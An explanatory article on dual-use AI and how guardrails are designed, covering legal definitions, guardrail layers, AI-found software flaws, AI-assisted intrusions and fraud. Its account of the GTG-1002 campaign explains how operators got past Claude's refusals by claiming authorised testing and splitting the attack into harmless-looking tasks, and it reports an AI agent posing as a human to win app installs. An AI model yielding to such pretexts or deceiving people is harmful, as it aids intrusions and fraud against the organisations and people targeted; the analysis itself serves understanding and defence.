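# Dual-use AI: whether it needs guardrails and how to design them

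## What dual use and guardrails mean

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find security flaws in a program can help a programmer fix them or an intruder exploit them. Developers and governments try to keep the benefit and limit the harm with guardrails. A guardrail is any measure that limits harmful use of an AI system, whether it is part of the model, the system around it, the terms of access, or the law. Many official documents call these measures safeguards.

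Knowing that an AI capability is dual-use is not enough to decide whether it needs a guardrail. Kitchen knives and cars are also dual-use, and societies restrict them to very different degrees. The decision depends on how much more harm people could do with the capability than without it, and on how much the guardrail would burden people who mean no harm.

### From export control to AI

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it came to mean goods with both civil and military applications. Governments that restricted arms sales also had to decide how to treat these goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states have coordinated their export controls since 1996, still uses the term in this narrow sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples of the dual-use goods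 the arrangement covers. A licensing officer in this system looks mainly at the buyer and the destination. Military use can be legitimate, as when an ally's air force buys avionics.

Biologists needed a broader definition of dual use. An experiment that explains how a pathogen spreads can also help an army, a terrorist or a lone scientist make it spread better. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council put this "dual use dilemma" at the centre of its report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Controls now had to consider knowledge as well as goods, and the distinction was between beneficial and harmful uses. Because so much of biology is dual-use in this broad sense, US policy later singled out a smaller class, "dual use research of concern", for extra review.

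Writers on AI mostly use "dual-use" in the biologists' broad sense. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes machine learning models as dual-use because they can serve beneficial or malicious purposes, and does not mention military use in that description. The narrow, civil-military sense also survives. The Congressional Research Service likens the most advanced AI models to the civil-military goods on the Wassenaar lists, and the US government has since applied export controls to AI models. A voice-cloning tool popular with swindlers is clearly dual-use in the broad sense but only marginally so in the narrow one. The broad sense is the useful one for guardrails, because most of the people they have to stop are civilians.

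The standard example of dual use in AI dates from 2022. Drug-discovery researchers had a generative model that proposed new molecules and a scoring rule that penalized predicted toxicity. They reversed the rule to reward it. In under six hours, the system proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them and published the result as a warning, without operational detail.

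*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer-drug design, rightly limits what the experiment proved. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a system and how many molecules it then proposes, but not that those molecules were toxic, since nobody synthesised or tested them. It also did not show that a malicious person could have made one.

### What general-purpose models change

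In the 2022 experiment, someone who understood the system had to change its objective, so the harmful version was a slightly different program from the helpful one. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can serve both helpful and harmful purposes without such a change. It uses the same parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it turns an input into an output) for both, so the developer has no separate harmful setting to lock.

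Users with opposite aims can send the same words. A widow might ask "How do I get into a phone when I don't know the passcode?" about her husband's phone, and a thief might ask it about a stolen one. Many requests make their purpose clear, but nobody could tell from this one which of the two sent it. Telling them apart requires knowing who they are and what they do next. This is the main reason guardrails extend beyond the model to accounts, contracts and courts.

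A second difficulty is foreseeing a model's uses and capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that people use general-purpose models in fields and products that the developer never considered. It adds that capabilities are hard to predict, because more data and computing power tend to improve a model but don't precisely indicate which dangerous tasks it will be able to do. A developer therefore has to design guardrails partly for uses it has not thought of.

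### The US definition of a "dual-use foundation model"

The best-known legal definition comes from the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A foundation model is, roughly, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as a dual-use one under section 3(k) of the order, a model had to fit these clauses:

- "trained on broad data". The training material comes from many fields. A model that has learned only from molecules or protein sequences would struggle to qualify.
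- "generally uses self-supervision". The model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without people labelling examples for it. The word "generally" makes this a typical feature more than a strict condition.
- "at least tens of billions of parameters". This is a threshold of size.
- "applicable across a wide range of contexts". This is the general-purpose element, and the nearest the definition comes to mentioning beneficial uses.
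- "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance". The performance that counts is on dangerous tasks, meaning those that could gravely threaten the country's security, its economy, or the health and safety of its public. The words about modification bring in a model that is harmless on release but that someone could cheaply retrain.

Three examples follow: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The third fits the term "dual use" awkwardly, because it concerns what the system itself might do rather than how its owner chooses to use it. The phrase "such as by" leaves the list open. The list omits fraud and surveillance, though a large enough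 fraud might count as a threat to economic security.

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model qualified even if users received it with technical safeguards meant to block the dangerous capabilities. Classification depended on what the model could do without those safeguards, so a developer could not avoid the category by training the model to refuse. This is sensible if guardrails can fail or be removed, but it also means that the label alone is not evidence that a model is dangerous in the form people actually use.

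The size threshold was debatable. The definition would almost certainly have excluded the 2022 drug-discovery system, which was a specialised tool, and the AI Safety Institute acknowledges that many smaller, specialised models can also be misused to cause harm. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, noted that AI researchers often use the term "foundation model" without any parameter threshold, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

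President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. A later order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, instead uses the category "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service, that order does not define the term but directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that identifies such models by their cyber capabilities. Its focus is narrower than that of the 2023 order, and companies' participation is voluntary. The old definition of *dual-use foundation model* remains, word for word, in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which cites one of its own publications as the source.

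It also survives in the AI Safety Institute's guidelines on misuse (NIST AI 800-1). These set seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse before a model exists to monitoring for misuse after release and disclosing how they manage the risk. The institute, which was part of NIST, issued a first draft in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second followed on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, with comments open until 15 March. NIST still listed it among its current drafts on 2 March 2026. By then the agency's AI centre had moved on to a new document, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026. The guidelines are voluntary, but a designer can use them as a well-organised checklist.

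### The kinds of guardrail

Guardrails come in layers. The first is inside the model and shapes its answers before anyone asks a question, and the last is the courts. All of these layers could apply to the question about the locked phone.

The developer can first leave material out of the training data. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests filtering out items such as biological sequence data and known images of child sexual abuse. For the phone question, a developer might drop manuals on breaking into handsets, though this would make the model less useful to honest repairers. But a model can work out things that it never read. Campbell and colleagues found that omitting sensitive data from the training of molecular models did not prevent the models from extrapolating to it. Deliberately adding noise to that data did degrade their predictions. These were specialised networks, not chatbots,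 so the finding suggests a risk for language models but doesn't measure it.

The next guardrail is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests or give a safer answer, such as telling the widow how to approach the phone's manufacturer. The AI Safety Institute calls such safeguards brittle because a model that declines a request will often comply once an adversary rewords it or adds text to it. A prompting method that gets past a model's guardrails is called a jailbreak.

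Around the model a developer can place classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests or answers and decide whether to let them through. The institute recommends human review behind them where appropriate. When a classifier flags the phone question, the operator can refuse it outright or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. The operator also chooses how cautious to be, and may block a band of probably harmless requests on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip through. That band is the safety margin. (AI 800-1 has a similar phrase, "margin of safety", for something else: the allowance a developer makes for the gap between the risk it measured before release and the real one.)

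Access rules determine who can use which capabilities. Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the public, so a forensic laboratory might receive a full answer about the phone when an anonymous user would not. Under staged release, a developer might give access first to cybersecurity professionals, who can fix problems before the wider public gets access.

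Developers can monitor accounts to detect misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. A question about a locked phone is unremarkable, but a user who asks it about forty different phones in a month looks like someone dealing in stolen goods. The developer can then limit or close the account. If the misuse is grave enough, the developer can return all users to an earlier version of the model or withdraw the model altogether.

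Contracts and law form the outermost layer. Terms of service give a company grounds to cut a user off, and criminal law applies to a thief whether or not they used a model. Executive Order 14409, for example, directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecutions of cybercrime that AI facilitates. Law mostly takes effect after the harm is done, but it can deter misuse and reach people whom the technical layers missed.

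Many of these guardrails depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. The only guardrails left in the model are its filtered training data and trained refusals, and further training can remove the refusals. The AI Safety Institute warns that once weights are widely available, the options for recalling them are severely limited. Some protection lies outside AI systems, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing vulnerable software. The institute thinks existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than anything about the model.

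### Errors, base rates and uplift

Four terms recur in arguments about whether guardrails work, and a hardware shop can illustrate them. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's customers each year want bolt cutters, and ten of them are thieves. The base rate, the share of malicious users before any check, is one in a thousand. The owner tells the staff to turn away anyone who seems suspicious. They stop nine of the ten thieves and refuse one honest customer in a hundred.

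Each honest customer the staff refuse is a false positive, and there are about a hundred of these. The thief they serve is a false negative. For an AI guardrail, a false positive is a legitimate request it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request it lets through. The staff sound accurate, but only nine of the 109 or so people they turn away are thieves, about one in twelve, because the base rate of thieves among customers is low. If half the customers were thieves, the same staff would almost always be right to refuse.

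Uplift is how much a system's help raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with what they could do without it. Suppose a thief gets through a lock in 60 of 100 attempts with a hacksaw and in 65 with the shop's bolt cutters, an uplift of five percentage points. If a rival across the road sells the same cutters to anyone, the uplift falls to roughly zero, however good the cutters are. Without the rival, and with one attempt per thief, the owner's rule prevents about half a break-in a year and turns away a hundred honest people. The rule isn't worthwhile if the locks protect garden sheds, but it might be well worthwhile if they protect an armoury.

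AI 800-1 makes the same comparison using marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. Researchers can measure it with what the AI Safety Institute calls an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with an AI system's help. For instance, novices might troubleshoot a laboratory procedure while the researchers check whether it worked. To isolate the system's contribution, the researchers also need to know how similar people do without it. The institute acknowledges that testers may lack the time and resources of a real attacker, that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run, and that success at one task may be a poor guide to success at another that looks similar. The methods are still changing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was released as a first draft for public comment on 24 November 2026, with comments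 due by 22 February 2027.

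## Both uses in cybersecurity

Security researchers and intruders both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner never meant to allow. Either may then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The researcher uses the exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, and the intruder uses it to break in. AI models can now find flaws and write exploits, and there is a substantial record of both researchers and intruders using them.

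### From a flaw to a patch, and from a flaw to an attack

Defenders and attackers who use a model to look for flaws in a widely used program do much the same work, up through building a working exploit. The model flags suspicious code. Many of these suspicions are wrong, so the next step is to reproduce the problem to confirm that it is real. Someone then has to judge how much damage the flaw could do, and building a working exploit is often the most convincing way to find out.

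| Step | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | Same | Same |
| Reproduce it | Same | Same |
| Build an exploit | Often, to prove severity | Usually, to get in |
| Decide whom to tell | Reports privately to the maintainers | Keeps it secret or sells it |
| Act on it | Maintainers write, test and release a patch | Picks targets that run the software and breaks in |
| Finish | Operators install the patch | Moves to other machines, then steals data or causes disruption |

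Unlike an attacker, a defender reports the flaw so that it can be fixed, but reporting it can still help attackers. Word of the report can leak before a patch exists. The patch can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and see what changed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual compromise. Researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

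A model can help most with the steps in the first three rows of the table, where a request is as ambiguous as the one about the locked phone. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and show where they are weak, also need help with many of the attacker's later steps, even though those steps look more incriminating.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The largest public record of defensive use comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. After a month, Anthropic reported that it and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them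 high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

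Far fewer of these flaws had been fixed. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The count was low partly because most reports were recent and some maintainers patch without announcing it. Overload also contributed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, users of a separate Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already publicly available.

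The backlog was still large nearly five months after the launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the 26,153 findings that Anthropic then claimed with its public ledger of reports. Only 2,736 had reached the ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. By either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a known fix. That percentage makes the programme look worse than it is, because nobody had yet confirmed most of the findings.

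Garrity, who writes for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixed ones. But withdrawn and duplicate entries make up about 9% of the ledger, which is roughly the share we would expect if Anthropic's figure is right. His evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. A maintainer with too little time could waste much of it by using Claude's ratings to decide which flaws to handle first.

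In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details, and rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. But outsiders can't check the most impressive part of the record until the patches are in place.

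OpenAI's defensive record is harder to count. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' cyber skills. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's September account of the model GPT-6 Astra, describes the programme as central to the company's approach but gives no total of flaws found or fixed. It does mention two previously unknown flaws that Astra came across during testing and that OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. The security firm Calif also used an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its work on the PHP flaws described below.

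The wider software industry is patching at an unusual pace. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that large vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month.

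### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

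The operators got past Claude's trained refusals by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the pattern across the accounts, closed them and warned the victims. Critics pointed out that Anthropic published few technical details that other companies could use to verify its report or look for the same intruders.

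By late 2026 such attacks were no longer rare. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used freely available software that directs an AI model through an intrusion. Its makers had built it for authorised testing, so the tools around the model were dual-use too. The attackers ran it on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

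The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. It still called the tools an uplift, because the software works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. An attacker who can try a thousand organisations instead of ten is more likely to find one that left a password exposed, even if every attempt uses an old method. In the NCSC's view, ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of these attacks, and the current tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

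### The hardest test so far

Real attacks show what people have done with AI, which may be well short of what the best models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' abilities on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest.

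Zero Energy imitates a well-secured company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
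|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

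Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack with the public version of the model. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their capability. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access from the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses. Because the safeguards were off, the result shows what someone could do after defeating them, but not how hard that would be. The lack of defenders may matter more. If these models are as easy to detect as the tools the NCSC has seen in real attacks, an alert team might have stopped some of the runs.

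Even with these limits, the change since April was large. The institute also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections.

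### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers need some way to turn such results into decisions. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are and requires stronger safeguards at each level. The highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. OpenAI puts a model there if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems.
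- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Both conditions concern hardened systems, whose owners have already taken strong precautions. A model that could break into only neglected networks would not qualify, though it could still do a lot of harm. The attacks the NCSC reported in November would fall below the threshold because they relied on familiar weaknesses.

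In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI assembled a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that became public between June and August. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less text. During the test, it also found and used the two unknown flaws mentioned above.

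Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it linked several previously unknown flaws into a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is good evidence of the skill in the first condition. It is weaker evidence for "many", because OpenAI describes only a few systems. It is also weaker evidence for the absence of human intervention, because OpenAI doesn't explain how much direction the experts gave. OpenAI was also grading its own product, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to delay a release. The Zero Energy result came three months later from an outside body and bears more on the second condition. The institute believes this result supports the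 Critical rating for both Astra models.

A model rated Critical can still be released. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that they reduced the risk enough to release the model, but at first gave only selected testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic had been more cautious in May, when it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. It later released a public version with stronger restrictions alongside one for vetted users.

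### When word leaks before the patch

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that looked worrying, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, Calif's researchers used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a way to take over machines running PHP. The exploit made it urgent to fix a bug that had seemed safe to ignore.

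The researchers reported the flaws to the maintainers and otherwise kept them secret for about ten weeks. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) puts the repair at around 200 changed files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. The plan was to publish the flaws and the patches together on Thursday, 22 October.

News of the flaws leaked on Tuesday. An anonymous forum post described them, people shared screenshots of the exploit tool, and Calif mistakenly published a video of it working. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) recounts that the team responded by bringing the release forward a day. He found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details that would have helped people protect themselves.

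Secrecy may have failed even earlier. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first recorded attempt to use the flaws came on 17 October, three days before the public leak, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Whoever made that first attempt had either heard about the flaws in advance or found them independently. Independent discovery is no longer far-fetched now that capable models are widely available.

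The patch protected operators only once they installed it. They spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some took their websites offline as a precaution, which was safe but disrupted services that no attacker had touched.

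*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers and breached a network affiliated with the US government. Intruders who appeared to be using AI agents also reached password data at a European government body. But the mass break-ins that many people feared had largely not happened by the end of October. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known break-ins can't settle that question, because a successful emergency response would also have kept the number low.

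### When there is no quick patch

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. Because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics rather than the code, organisations have to replace the affected methods with others, such as the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

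The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They told the public that the weaknesses existed, posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the vulnerable methods, describe how they had found the weaknesses or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening their models' safeguards, so that the models would not help anyone else develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

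In the PHP case, the researchers needed secrecy for weeks, until a patch was ready, but here the secret has to last until the world has changed its cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027. Many organisations have fewer engineers and older equipment, and will probably take longer.

Partial disclosure also carries a risk. An announcement gives defenders a reason to hurry, but capable rivals also learn from it that there is something to find and that AI can find it. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the method gives defenders more time but does not prevent the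 attack. Its value then depends on how much of the switch they complete before someone else works out the method.

### What decides who gains

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it added. Three months later, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC reported in November was the first sign that attackers were catching up.

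Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term because they can adopt the tools more freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems risks shutting down a ward, so it needs tests, approvals and someone accountable. Chismon doesn't think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on yet.

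The time it takes to install a patch matters just as much. A system is exposed from the day an attacker has a working exploit until its operator installs the patch. Suppose an operator takes 20 days to install patches, and attackers used to need 30 days to turn a new patch into an exploit. The operator was then protected ten days before the exploit was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same operator is exposed for 18 days. This is why the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises this advice.

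Developers can try to give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first, although some critics argue that open access would help defenders more. The head start is short. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have only those few months to find flaws, write patches and install them, and Project Glasswing spent its first five months mostly on finding flaws.

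## Both uses in fraud and impersonation

Fraud is harder than hacking to guard against by reading requests. A request for a working exploit is at least unusual, but a scammer mostly needs ordinary things, such as a friendly email, a translation or a recording of a particular voice. Much of the work of preventing fraud therefore falls to the companies that check speakers' consent, carry phone calls and move money.

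### Why the request reveals so little

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to polish this message: "Hi Gran, I've lost my phone and this is my new number. Can you ring me?" A grandson who has lost his phone could send this text, and so could a stranger posing as him. The text becomes fraudulent only when the stranger sends it, and the harm comes later, when the grandmother transfers her savings. The chatbot's developer may not see either of these steps.

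Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, conclude that a message's content generally can't reveal the sender's intention. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, makes a similar argument about faked recordings and images. People object to them because someone presents them as real, and a filter can't detect that from the file.

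The best test of this problem concerns romance-baiting, in which a swindler spends weeks building a friendship or romance and then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, generated 250 week-long conversations of this kind and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams. On romance-baiting, every flag from all three filters was a mistake about some harmless remark. The conversations covered only the friendly stages, before the swindler extracts any money, so the filters had almost nothing fraudulent to find. (The other two filters, from OpenAI and Google, mainly target abusive language and missed every kind of scam.)

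A model can still refuse a user who openly asks for help with a swindle. But even a developer with strict cyber classifiers may leave fraud out of them, as Anthropic does. Each of the main capabilities that help swindlers also has common honest uses:

| Capability | Honest use | Fraudulent use |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive or translated text | Customer service, letters in a second language | Scam messages without the usual clumsy phrasing |
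| Voice cloning | Restoring a patient's own voice, narration, dubbing | A faked relative who needs bail money |
| Synthetic video | Films, staff training | A faked executive who orders a transfer, or a faked celebrity who recommends an investment |
| Pattern-finding | A bank spotting an unusual payment | Picking out people with savings and few friends |

### How much people lose, and how much of it involves AI

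The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The trade news site PPC Land notes that this edition was the first to separate losses in cases that mention AI. There were 22,364 such cases, with reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
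|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, a scammer poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending money. Scams that fake a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, fall under the category of romance and false friendship and account for just over $5 million.

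These figures cover losses in complaints that mention AI. They aren't enough to measure uplift, because the losses AI caused may be very different. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved, so the true share may be much higher. Other victims may wrongly suspect AI, and some swindlers would have taken the money without it.

The higher average loss in AI-related complaints partly reflects the type of fraud involved. These complaints averaged about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700, but investment fraud, where losses are largest, makes up a bigger share of them. Within investment fraud, the gap is proportionally much smaller, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints against $118,500 overall. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses.

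People reported losing about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency. Imposter scams accounted for $3.5 billion of this, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The agency doesn't report AI-enabled scams separately, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase to AI. Reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, and in a consumer alert the FTC (2026) attributes this partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which scammers can send by the million without a language model.

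### What AI adds to a swindler's work

AI most clearly helps fraudsters by cutting their costs. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, cites research on spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to one person. The research found that free AI tools had cut the cost of each message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

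Heiding and Lermen tested whether such cheap messages work. They recruited 108 older volunteers in California for a study of email behaviour and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link, which is about one click for every 22 of the 268 emails sent. Each click would therefore cost a scammer about $100 at the old price per message and less than $3 at the new one. The comparison is rough because the prices come from a different set of emails, and a click is still several steps from a payment.

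The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group of participants rate AI-written emails that drew on public social media data, and another rate phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI-written emails aroused less suspicion, especially when they were well personalised. The group that read them also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing, which may explain a little of the difference. Because they were asked to rate the emails, both groups may also have read them more or less carefully than they read their own mail. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on workplace phishing, cautions that messages that are cheaper to produce are not necessarily convincing, and that some added details make readers more suspicious.

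Long conversations may matter more than single emails. Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would text with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called its companionship "almost addictive".

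The experiment shows that 2025 models could keep up a human persona for a week well enough to win favours from people who were expecting a human. Later models are considerably more capable. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) takes the experiment as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and extracting compliance. That claim is too strong, because the sample was small and the human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, not experienced swindlers. They also recommended a different app from the one the AI did.

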